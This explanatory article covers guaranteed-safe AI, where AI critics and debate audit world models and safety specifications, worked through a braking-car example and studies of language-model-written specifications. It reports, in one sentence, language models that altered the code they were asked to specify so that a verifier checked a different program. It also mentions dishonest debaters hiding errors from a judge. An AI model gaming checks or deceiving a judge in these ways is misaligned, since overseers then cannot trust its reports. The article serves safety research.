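# Using competing AI systems to find flaws in world models and safety specifications

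## What would AI critics examine, and why does safety depend on it?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated bounds, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't. Engineers already produce such guarantees for aircraft controllers and some small pieces of software, and some researchers argue that powerful AI systems should have them too. To produce one, someone must first write a description of the world in which the system acts and a statement of which outcomes are acceptable. AI systems increasingly draft both. One proposal is to have other AI systems search the drafts for cases where they fail, factors they leave out and assumptions that are false.

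### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework that most of this discussion uses. It argues that testing alone is too weak for high-stakes systems and proposes three components instead. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that reasons about the world model to check whether the system meets the specification.

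In the formal version, a policy π is the rule by which the AI system picks its actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution to allow for cases in which nobody knows the odds. The specification ψ gives every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The guarantee holds if the number lies in a range people have agreed to permit. V checks whether the system meets the specification in the model, not in the real world, so the proof can succeed even if the model is wrong or the specification permits something terrible.

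Dalrymple and colleagues do require the model to cover all real future effects that bear on the specification, but the verifier cannot test this because it has only the model to work with. They also give a simple way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. The proof does not provide ε, so somebody still has to supply a believable value.

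### A car that stops in 21 metres

Take a self-driving car travelling at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Its world model assumes that the car needs 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and that its brakes then slow it at 7 m/s². The specification requires the car to stop within 25 metres of the point where the obstacle comes into view. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

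$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 14 \times 0.5 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 7} = 7 + 14 = 21 \text{ metres.}$$

The verifier confirms the claim with four metres to spare.

On a wet road, the same brakes may slow the car by only 4 m/s². The braking distance then grows from 14 to 24.5 metres, and the car needs 31.5 metres in all to stop. The arithmetic in the original proof was correct, but the proof started from a false assumption. One counterexample, a concrete case in which a claim of the model or specification fails, is enough to show this.

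A second flaw, which is harder to see, is that the model includes no other traffic. Suppose a van follows ten metres behind the car at the same speed, and its driver takes one second to react to the brake lights. Even if the van brakes as hard as the car, it needs a gap of 14 metres, so it hits the car. The van's presence is an omitted variable, a factor that affects the real outcome but is missing from the model. More accurate values for the variables already in the model would not help. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that calibration, which brings a model's stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies, cannot by itself repair missing variables or a wrong structure.

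The specification is also flawed because it does not forbid being hit from behind. Adding only the van to the model would not change the verdict, because the car can stop within 25 metres and still be struck. Adding only a clause against rear collisions would not change it either, because a model without other vehicles satisfies that clause automatically. The clause would be vacuous, meaning that it is satisfied without constraining the behaviour it was meant to constrain. The model and the specification have to change together, and a critic who reads only one of them could easily miss that. Braking at about 5.4 m/s² would use the full 25 metres and leave the van barely enough room, but the original specification does not favour that stop over the harder one.

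### Models that allow too much on purpose

The standard protection against a false assumption is a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. In the example, the author replaces the fixed braking value of 7 m/s² with a range from 4 to 7 m/s². The verifier must now check the whole range, which gives stopping distances from 21 to 31.5 metres, so the proof that the car stops within 25 metres correctly fails. The author can get a valid proof by capping the speed at about 12.2 m/s (44 km/h), where even the weakest braking stops the car within 25 metres, or by relaxing the limit to 31.5 metres.

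This approach is useful because nobody needs to know exactly how wet the road is. A vague model can still support a valid guarantee, as long as the possibilities it allows include the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way. The model would list the things a person might do, and the verifier would have to confirm that the specification holds for each of them.

The claim that a model is sound can be false. On ice that permits only 2 m/s², the car needs 56 metres to stop, but the wider range of 4 to 7 m/s² excludes ice. The model also still omits the van. An author could widen the model until it allowed any grip and any traffic at any distance, but then no moving car would meet a useful specification. Sceptics of the framework doubt that anyone can build a model of something like human psychology that is sound and still narrow enough to prove anything. Its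 advocates largely concede this for chatbots and other open-ended uses. They focus on power grids, supply chains and similar systems, where the science is better.

The framework's second safeguard is runtime monitors, which compare observations during operation with the model's predictions and hand control to a backup controller when the two diverge. A monitor that measures grip could detect the wet road and slow the car before any obstacle appears. It would help little with the van, because if nobody has considered traffic from behind, the collision may well be the first observation that contradicts the model.

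### Sound proofs with gaps around them

Software already offers examples of this. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a data-compression program. The proof was written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The tester, with help from the AI system Claude, used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. According to the findings that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the application code, but they did turn up two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One came from a missing specification and let an attacker knock the program out of service. The other was a memory error in the underlying runtime software, whose correctness was assumed in the proof.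 This is only one program and two bugs, but both were where the framework would predict, in the specification and the assumptions rather than in what was proved. The verifier can also be wrong. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a July fix for a fault that could make its proof checker accept a false theorem.

Experts can also miss flaws in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and it forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But it doesn't require the shared elements to be in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a verifier would approve that program.

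The best evidence on world models comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five language models to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each, which gave 135 models. Of these, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked that they ran, that their probabilities added up, and that their states and actions were consistent. Only 28 matched the reference model that the researchers had written. The usual error on the games was adding structure that the description did not support. Claude Opus 5 passed the audit all 27 times but matched the reference only once, and in one game it added bid levels that the description had ruled out. Extra structure does little harm when it only lets the surroundings do more than they really can (over-approximation), but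 extra moves for the players are more harmful, because a plan may then depend on a move that does not exist.

In open-ended situations, such as the sharing of scarce resources, the language models mostly made the opposite error and left structure out. Four of the five reproduced only 21 to 38 per cent of the structure that the researchers expected, which is a large-scale omitted-variable problem. These figures probably overstate how many of the formal models were bad, because one situation can have several reasonable formalisations and the scoring penalises harmless differences in the level of detail. Djaffal and colleagues also did not measure whether any plan went wrong as a result. Still, the gap between 134 and 28 is wide enough to show that a mechanical check provides very little evidence about whether a model is faithful.

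### From AI authors to AI critics

The framework's rankings show how much depends on the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At Level 2, a learned system generates causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and Level 5 uses no model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Specifications have their own scale, from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The stopping rule for the car is a Level 3 specification, meaning it is hand-written,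 formal and narrow. At Level 5 on this scale, an AI system writes the specification from parts that humans audit.

If language models write the world model as a program, Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly it is audited. The same program can therefore support a weak guarantee or, if it survives enough scrutiny, a fairly strong one. That scrutiny depends on experts who can read such programs, and their time is scarce.

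The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has come to a similar view through its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on the framework. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because general-purpose ones seemed likely to acquire many of the needed skills anyway, and put the money into tools instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, its director Nora Ammann expects teams of people and AI agents to write models and specifications together and AI to do much of the proving. She writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", where the trust base is whatever one has to take on faith for a proof to mean anything. As proofs become easy to produce and reliable, the remaining risk is concentrated in the parts that no proof covers, and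 Ammann asks for auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

The idea of giving that work to AI came from Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate the framework. In 2024 they suggested, in a single sentence, that AI systems could critique proposed specifications or generate cases in which two candidates differ. The car example shows why generating such cases is useful. Suppose one candidate rule is "stop within 25 metres" and the other is "stop before reaching the obstacle". If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead on a dry road, the car stops in 21 metres, which satisfies the first rule and breaks the second. If it appears 40 metres ahead on a wet road, the car stops in 31.5 metres, which breaks the first rule and satisfies the second. A person can use those two cases to say which rule they meant without reading any formal logic. In reply to critics, the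 framework's advocates have since proposed a similar approach for world models, in which an AI assistant looks for consequences of a draft that would surprise the people writing it.

An assistant that works alongside the author, and perhaps runs on the same underlying AI system, may well share the author's blind spots. A more adversarial arrangement separates the roles of author, critic and judge. The author is the AI system, alone or with people, that writes the world model or specification. The critic is a separate AI system assigned to find flaws in it. The judge is the person, program or AI system that decides whether an objection stands. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is one such arrangement.

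The question the judge has to settle depends on the flaw. An objection about wet roads is partly a matter of measurement, and a braking test can decide it. An objection about the missing van depends on whether such vans occur where the car will drive. The complaint that the specification ignores rear collisions concerns what people want, and Lahiri observes that the user is the only authority on that. The author may also be able to answer an objection. The objections about the van and the wet road are correct if the car will drive on a public road, but both are false alarms if it will only ever run alone on a closed, dry test track.

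## How does a contest between author and critics work?

Whether the van matters depends on where the car will drive, so the author has to state that before anyone can usefully attack the model. A contest therefore begins with a submission that includes the author's assumptions as well as the model and the specification. There is no standard procedure yet, but most of the parts exist in program verification and in research on AI debate. Put together, one round looks like this:

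1. The author submits the world model, the safety specification, a list of assumptions and the verifier's proof.
2. The critics search for flaws. They may run the model, use a solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas), replay recorded data or read accident reports.
3. For each flaw, a critic files an objection that someone else can check. The critic names the claim under attack, gives a case in which it fails and states the correct result.
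4. The author replies, and the judge upholds or rejects the objection.
5. The author repairs whatever the upheld objections have shown to be wrong.
6. The verifier redoes the proof, since the old one was about a different model.
7. The critics attack the new version, unless a stopping rule ends the contest.

Stating the correct result in step 3 is important. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes language models that wrote world models for games as programs and revised them after seeing where the programs failed. In one set of 20 runs, every data sample included cases governed by a rule that the program lacked, but none of the 20 programs had the rule after six revisions. An audit of the set-up found one possible reason. The feedback cut off each failure report at 200 characters and never included the expected values, so it showed the language model that its program had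 failed but not what the program should have returned.

### Two rounds with the braking car

Suppose the author submits the original car model, with its proof that the car stops within the 25-metre limit. One of the listed assumptions is that the car will drive on public roads in any weather.

In round one, a critic objects that rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s² and proposes a braking test on a wet stretch of the route. The test confirms the figure, and the judge upholds the objection. Another critic claims the car takes 0.8 seconds to react rather than 0.5, which would increase the stopping distance to 25.2 metres. The author produces timing logs in which no reaction takes longer than 0.5 seconds, so the judge rejects the objection as a false alarm. The author then widens the braking range to 4–7 m/s² and caps the speed at 12.2 m/s. The verifier confirms that the car now stops within 24.7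 metres even with the weakest braking.

In round two, a critic points to the van following ten metres behind. With a reaction time of one second, the van travels 12.2 metres before it starts to brake, so it still hits the car. The critic submits camera footage of vehicles following that closely on the route, and a run of the model with the van included, which ends in a collision. The people who commissioned the car confirm that they want to avoid such collisions. The judge upholds the objection, and the author adds the van to the model and a clause against rear collisions to the specification.

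The obvious repair is to brake more gently, but it fails. On a wet road at 12.2 m/s, the car would have to spread its braking over at least 20.8 metres to give the van enough room. With the 6.1 metres that it covers while reacting, it would need 26.9 metres to stop, so the repair would break the original rule. If the car brakes at b and the van can manage only 4 m/s², a speed v has to satisfy both of these conditions:

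$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} \le 10 + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Adding them removes b and leaves 1.5v + v²/8 ≤ 35, which limits the speed to just under 11.8 m/s. The author chooses 11.7 m/s and braking at 3.6 m/s². The car then stops in 24.9 metres, and the van stops about 20 centimetres behind it. The proof holds only for vans that keep at least ten metres away, travel at the car's speed, react within a second and brake at 4 m/s² or more. The author adds these conditions to the list of assumptions, where critics can attack them.

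Because a repair can undo an earlier one, the author should keep every upheld counterexample and test each new version against all of them. *CASSANDRA* (2026), a system that uses a language model to write and revise world models as code, accepts a revision only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of validation cases. This guards against fixes based on a wrong idea, which may work for the case at hand but make the model worse elsewhere.

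In *PatchWorld* (2026), a program tests a world model by replaying recorded data against it, and a language model then repairs the world model. The process stops when no counterexample remains, the budget of rounds runs out, or no proposed revision improves the score. A safety contest could stop under the same three conditions, but it should not treat them all as a pass. If the budget runs out or the author can't find an improvement while an upheld objection is still open, the system has a known flaw. If the critics find nothing more, the value of that result depends on how skilled they are and how hard they looked.

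### What settles an objection

The two rounds involved several kinds of objection, and the judge could not handle them all in the same way.

| Kind of objection | Example | What settles it | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One rule requires a stop from 14 m/s within 25 metres, and another forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² | A solver shows that no behaviour satisfies both | A program |
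| Failing input | The model allows braking at 4 m/s², and at 14 m/s the car then needs 31.5 metres | A run of the model on that input | A program |
| False assumption | The model assumes 7 m/s² on a wet road | A braking test or existing measurements | The judge, from the data |
| Missing variable | The model has no van | Evidence that vans follow this closely on the route and that they change the outcome | The judge, who weighs the evidence |
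| Wrong statement of what people want | The specification ignores rear collisions | A decision about what is acceptable | The people concerned |

Competition helps most with finding contradictions and failing inputs. A program can check thousands of such objections quickly, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result, so a critic can win only by finding a case that really fails. A false alarm wastes only a little computing time, so it makes sense to add more critics and let them search in different ways.

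Assumptions about the world are slower to settle because somebody has to take measurements. Ten critics can propose a hundred braking tests in a minute, but there may be time to run only three on the test track. Missing variables are harder still, because anyone can list things that a model leaves out, such as crosswinds or the driver's mood, and most of them won't affect the result. The critic should therefore have to show both that the factor occurs and that it changes the outcome. Otherwise, competition would mostly produce longer lists, especially if critics were rewarded for every item.

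When a dispute is about what people want, critics can clarify the choice, but people have to make it. Suppose a child steps into a dry road 18 metres ahead of the repaired car. If the car brakes at 3.6 m/s², it needs 24.9 metres to stop and hits the child. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 15.6 metres and spares the child, but the van then hits the car. Almost everyone would choose the collision with the van, but the specification doesn't rank the two collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, in which some rules take priority over others. A critic can find cases where two rules conflict, and people then have to decide which rule takes priority.

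### Loops that return counterexamples

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and hardware, has used a similar cycle for decades. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one program proposes a design and another looks for an input on which it fails. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, applied the method to "sketches", which are programs with holes in them. The programmer also supplies a specification that gives the correct output P(x) for every input x. If S(x, c) is the output of the sketch with the values c in its holes, the task is to find values for which

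$$\exists c \; \forall x : \; P(x) = S(x, c),$$

that is, a single choice of c that works for every x. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start a list with one random input.
2. Find values c that give the correct output for every input on the list. If there are none, stop, because nobody can complete the sketch.
3. Check whether c gives the correct output for all possible inputs. If it does, stop and return c.
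4. If it does not, the checker returns an input on which c fails. Add that input to the list and go back to step 2.

The speed cap from round one is a small example. The unknown c is the highest speed at which the car always stops within 25 metres, and x is any braking value from 4 to 7 m/s². If the list starts with 7 m/s², the first proposal is about 15.5 m/s. The checker returns 4 m/s², at which the car would need almost 38 metres to stop. With both values on the list, the next proposal is 12.2 m/s, which passes.

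The loop must end because the sketch has a finite number of possible inputs, and in practice it often ends long before trying them all. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it to complete one stage of AES, a widely used encryption standard, which meant filling in tables totaling 32,768 bits. That stage has far too many possible inputs to test one by one, but the loop finished in 655 iterations, which took about an hour.

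Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, used counterexamples to adjust a model instead of a design. Their method starts with a detailed model that is too large to check and merges many of its states to produce a coarser one. The coarse model is a sound over-approximation, so if it meets the specification, the detailed model does too. If the coarse model fails, the software tests whether the detailed model can reproduce the failure. If it can, the software reports the failure to the user. If it can't, the failure is spurious, meaning that it exists only because of the merging, and the software splits one of the merged states to remove it and checks the coarse model again.

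Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the coarse model merges green and yellow into a single state called "go", it allows the light to stay on "go" forever, so the claim that the light always returns to red fails. The detailed model does not allow this, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the problem. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two other versions of the checking software could not verify, the method found a subtle error after three refinements. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that such a loop can begin with a very crude model and add detail only until the proof succeeds.

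### Checking against the world

Each of these loops checks a design or a simplified model against a reference that is assumed to be correct. The reference is the detailed model for Clarke and colleagues, and the specification for Solar-Lezama's group. The checker cannot detect a mistake in the reference itself. A critic of a world model has to compare the model with the world, which nobody can load into a solver.

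In the car example, a checker that tests every braking value from 4 to 7 m/s² will never try the 2 m/s² that the car might get on ice. Abstraction refinement could make this worse. If someone proposed the icy stop as a counterexample, the software would dismiss it as spurious because the detailed model could not reproduce it.

Recorded data can partly fill this gap. The replay in *PatchWorld* compares the model's predictions with observations and sorts the failures by type, which separates errors in the predicted state from programs that won't load. The repair request then includes up to 16 counterexamples, each with the input, the expected output and the actual output. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes another way to direct the search when the true behaviour of the surroundings is unknown. Its system keeps several candidate models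 and points the language model to the situations in which they disagree. For instance, if one candidate has the car braking at 7 m/s² in the rain and another at 4, braking in the rain is a good thing to test. But if all the candidates leave out the van, comparing them won't reveal the omission, and neither will recordings from an empty road.

High average accuracy does little to protect against a missing rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports another 12 runs, in which nine programs ended up correct about 99.9 per cent of the time and failed only on cases governed by the missing rule. A critic who files one of those cases provides more useful information than the overall score does.

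### Debate as a game

If no program can settle a dispute, the judge may be a person who understands the subject less well than the AI systems do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for this situation. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

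The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plausible partly because many important claims are general. To establish that a car always stops in time, the author has to cover every road and every speed, but a critic needs only one case where it doesn't. Irving and colleagues also let a debater win by exposing a flaw in a single argument of the opponent's, which keeps the debate short.

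They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. The judge could never count them, so Bob asks Alice for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is false, at least one of the two smaller totals must also be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way. After 40 steps a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

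This makes the judge's work easy, but Bob can only know which half to pick if he can count primes himself. Irving and colleagues present their central claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In some recursive debates, where each claim breaks down into further claims, a dishonest debater can hide an error so well that the opponent cannot find it.

The same narrowing can work for ordinary software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system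 runs a different version. The judge can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

Counterexample-guided synthesis has the same logical form as a two-move debate. The author chooses c, the critic chooses x, and the judge checks whether P(x) equals S(x, c). In theory, longer debates let a judge with modest computing power settle much harder questions if both sides play perfectly.

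But debate differs from the contest over a world model in two ways. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly to train an AI system to give answers it could defend, and the trained system would not have to debate every answer, whereas the contest uses the critics' objections to audit the world model. Debate also allows both debaters to defend the same answer, while a critic's job is to find flaws, so it may object even to a sound model.

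Halving a dispute is also of limited use for world models. Two debaters who disagree about a long simulation can narrow the disagreement to a single step, but Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. The world models in the guaranteed-safety framework usually involve chance.

Debate also needs evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which two debaters cannot usefully argue about if the judge never sees the coin. The judge can order a braking test for the wet road, but for the van needs traffic records that neither the author nor the critic controls.

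## How can critics find errors in a formal specification?

A critic can object to a specification by giving a concrete case in which the formula conflicts with the intention, as long as a person or system can judge which is right, and seldom needs traffic records to do so.

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs it may return. Suppose the repaired car has a speed limiter, a small program that receives a requested speed r and returns the speed s at which the car will drive. It should return r or 11.7 m/s, whichever is smaller. A correct specification has two lines, "requires r ≥ 0" and "ensures s = min(r, 11.7)". There are five common ways to get those lines wrong.

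| Error | Requires | Ensures | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | r ≥ 0 | s ≤ 11.7 | A limiter that always returns 0, so the car never moves |
| Precondition too strong | 0 ≤ r ≤ 11.7 | s = min(r, 11.7) | A limiter that returns every request unchanged, even 14 m/s |
| Vacuous specification | r ≥ 0 | if r < 0, then s = 0 | Any program |
| Contradiction | r > 14 and r < 0 | s = min(r, 11.7) | Any program, because no input meets the first line |
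| Wrong requirement | r ≥ 0 | s = min(r, 14) | A limiter that enforces the 50 km/h limit, at which the car can't stop in time on a wet road |

Contradictions are easier to notice in the postcondition than in the precondition. If the postcondition required both s = r and s ≤ 11.7, no program could handle a request for 14 m/s, and the verifier would reject every program the author tried. A contradictory precondition is harder to notice because it lets every program pass.

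A real specification can be too weak in one part and too strong in another. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for the program, and the verifier accepted it. The postcondition is too weak because it covers only lower-case letters and allows the result to be any capital letter, so a program that turned every "a" into "Q" would pass. The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters such as "+" that the program handles correctly. Fixing the specification requires strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition, but the verifier's approval doesn't show that either change is needed.

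### Checking that the specification constrains something

A critic can find vacuous and contradictory specifications without knowing what anyone wants. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, a solver has to confirm three statements:

$$\exists x: P(x) \qquad \forall x: P(x) \Rightarrow \exists y: Q(x,y) \qquad \exists x,y: P(x) \wedge \neg Q(x,y)$$

The first is false if no input meets the precondition. The second is false if some permitted input has no acceptable output. The third is false if the specification permits every output for every permitted input. The critic should repeat the third check for each clause, since one useful clause is enough for the whole specification to pass even if another clause is vacuous. For a safety specification, the solver also needs the world model's constraints. The clause against rear collisions passes the check on its own and fails only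 when the solver is told that the model contains no other vehicles.

Misu and colleagues found that these errors are common in specifications that have already passed a verifier. They collected 14,936 verified specifications for Java programs, most written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 3,395 (22.7 per cent) had no postcondition, and in 1,888 of those cases the language model had returned the program without a specification. In another 840 cases the language model had changed the code it was supposed to describe, so the verifier had checked a different program. The share of verified specifications without a postcondition depended heavily on the prompt, at about a third for two sets of prompts and 2.6 per cent for another.

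The older tool Houdini had the highest pass rate, 94 per cent on one of the two benchmarks. Houdini generates many candidate clauses from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps them all, even when they contradict each other. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. The first of the three checks, or a single test with a valid input, would have exposed these specifications as faulty.

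### Altering the program

Weak postconditions are harder to find because they do rule something out. Mutation testing measures how much:

1. Start with a program that is known to be correct and a specification that it satisfies.
2. Make many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus.
3. Run the verifier on each faulty copy.
4. Count the copies that fail. A faulty copy that still passes is a counterexample to the specification.

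Misu and colleagues made 33 faulty copies of the case-swapping program and calculated the share that failed verification against each specification. An earlier benchmark had introduced this measure as a completeness score. The flawed specification scored 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an empty one, which permits any output, and 0.94 for an exact one.

The scores put the three specifications in the right order, but a critic should be careful with them. The exact specification can't reach 1 because two of the "faulty" copies behave like the original. The empty one should score 0, but the verifier sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the specification, such as a range check in the altered code that it can't prove. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the apparent detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty behaviour, and the rest were timeouts and other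 failures. The score also gives the author little guidance. Removing the bad precondition from the case-swapping specification fixes one of its two defects but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39.

Spec-Harness, built by Misu and colleagues, alters the outputs instead of the program. It takes an input with its correct output and uses the verifier to check whether the specification permits that pair. Then it changes the output, for instance by adding or subtracting 1, and checks again. It also tests whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects inputs that make the program crash. It reports four separate scores and counts a verdict only if the verifier can prove it.

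When the speed limiter receives a request for 14 m/s, the correct output is 11.7 m/s. If the specification also permits 10.7, the postcondition is too weak. If it excludes the request, the precondition is too strong. In either case, the author learns which line to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

By this test, only 35.6 per cent of the verified specifications both permitted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and ruled out at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. That figure is approximate. Two doctoral students with long experience of Java judged 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and their overall judgement matched the automatic result in 67 cases.

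Misu and colleagues then gave the four scores to coding agents while the agents were writing specifications, and tested the resulting specifications on cases the agents had never seen. The share of adequate specifications from OpenAI's Codex rose from 60 to 75 per cent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 per cent on the other. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 52 to 62 per cent and from 23 to 28 per cent, and a third agent gained 6 and 3 points. Only three of these six gains were statistically significant. Stronger specifications are also harder to prove. Claude Code's pass rate with the verifier fell from 68 to 45 per cent on the harder benchmark, so an author judged by proofs alone would have had a reason to ignore the criticism.

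### When the program may be wrong

All of this assumes a correct program to start from. But people often write a specification to find out whether a program is correct, and an incorrect program can mislead the specification's author. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three language models had to write a specification from the written requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct.

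A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. To see whether verification failed for the right reason, Wang and colleagues turned each specification into checks that run alongside the program and tried up to 40 test inputs. A faithful specification should stop all the runs that give wrong answers and no others. By this standard, each language model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 wrote 694 specifications that made verification fail, but the researchers could confirm only 235 as faithful. The true number may be higher, since another 303 of its specifications were too complex for the method to classify.

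The more dangerous result is a wrong program that passes, which happened in 185 of 2,709 attempts (about 7 per cent). In 74 of those cases, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, it described the bug as intended behaviour. Vacuity checks and mutation testing don't catch this second kind of error, because a specification can be precise about the wrong behaviour, so the critic has to compare it with the original requirement.

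It seems sensible to let whoever writes the specification see the program and to give a critic only the requirement, since the critic looks for cases and doesn't have to produce a proof. Hiding the program from the writer too would be another remedy, but it makes the specifications harder to prove. When Wang and colleagues tried this with the 500 correct programs, the verifier could prove only 9 per cent of the specifications, compared with 18 per cent when the writer saw both the requirement and the program and 23 per cent when it saw the program alone. Their example is a contest problem that defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, which the program solves with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote down the step-by-step definition, which was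 arguably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't do the induction needed to connect the definition to the formula.

Wang and colleagues also tested a form of repair in which the language model, given a second prompt, judges whether the specification needs more work. On wrong programs, this raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25 to 29 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse, because it kept revising specifications that were already right.

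### Testing a specification on concrete cases

A failed proof can be the fault of the specification, the program or the prover, but single pairs of input and output are easier to check. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six language models to specify 164 short Python tasks in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A language model then had to prove that each specification permits the correct pairs. It also tried to prove the same of ten wrong pairs per task, and each success counted as a flaw in the specification.

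Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, did best, with specifications that passed every test on 28 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers ran the correct pairs against specifications that experts had written and reviewed by hand, those passed on only 30 per cent of the tasks, so most of the shortfall must come from the language model that wrote the proofs. A critic therefore learns very little from failing to prove that a specification permits a correct output, whereas a proof that it permits a wrong output reveals a real flaw.

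Test cases can also come before the specification. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, gave GPT-5 requirements in plain English and asked for examples that should satisfy each requirement and examples that should violate it. They used Alloy, a language for describing how the things in a system relate to one another. For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 proposed an enrolled student as a permitted case and an enrolled professor who is not a student as a forbidden one.

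A specification that requires every student to be enrolled somewhere would accept the forbidden case, so the test exposes the error. But neither test catches the rule "no professor is enrolled", which was the most common wrong answer among the researchers' own students. That rule wrongly bars people who are both professors and students from enrolling. Catching this error requires a test case with someone in both roles.

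Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 for 258 test cases covering 43 requirements. When the prompt contained several worked examples, 247 of the cases (96 per cent) were valid. With no examples, only 46 per cent were valid, mostly because GPT-5 got the syntax wrong. The researchers then ran the cases against thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. With one permitted and one forbidden case per requirement, an average of 38.1 per cent of the wrong specifications went undetected. With five of each, an average of 6.4 per cent did. These averages cover only the 35 requirements for which every case was valid, and the excluded requirements were probably among the harder ones. Even with five of each, the cases caught every wrong specification for only five of the 35 requirements.

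In three runs, GPT-5 produced 14 invalid cases, which contradicted the reference specification. Nine of them came from the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but in the reference specification it means professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake. If an AI author and an AI critic both misread the word this way, the tests will agree with the incorrect specification and won't reveal the error.

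The remedy is to show the case to someone who knows the domain. For example, a university administrator can answer this question without reading Alloy: "Professor Adams, who is also a student, takes a course taught by Professor Brown. They have never taught together. Is this allowed?" Alloy can search for such examples itself and draw them as diagrams, but a person can't look at thousands of them every time the specification changes, so the critic needs a way to choose the few that matter.

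### Comparing two formalisations

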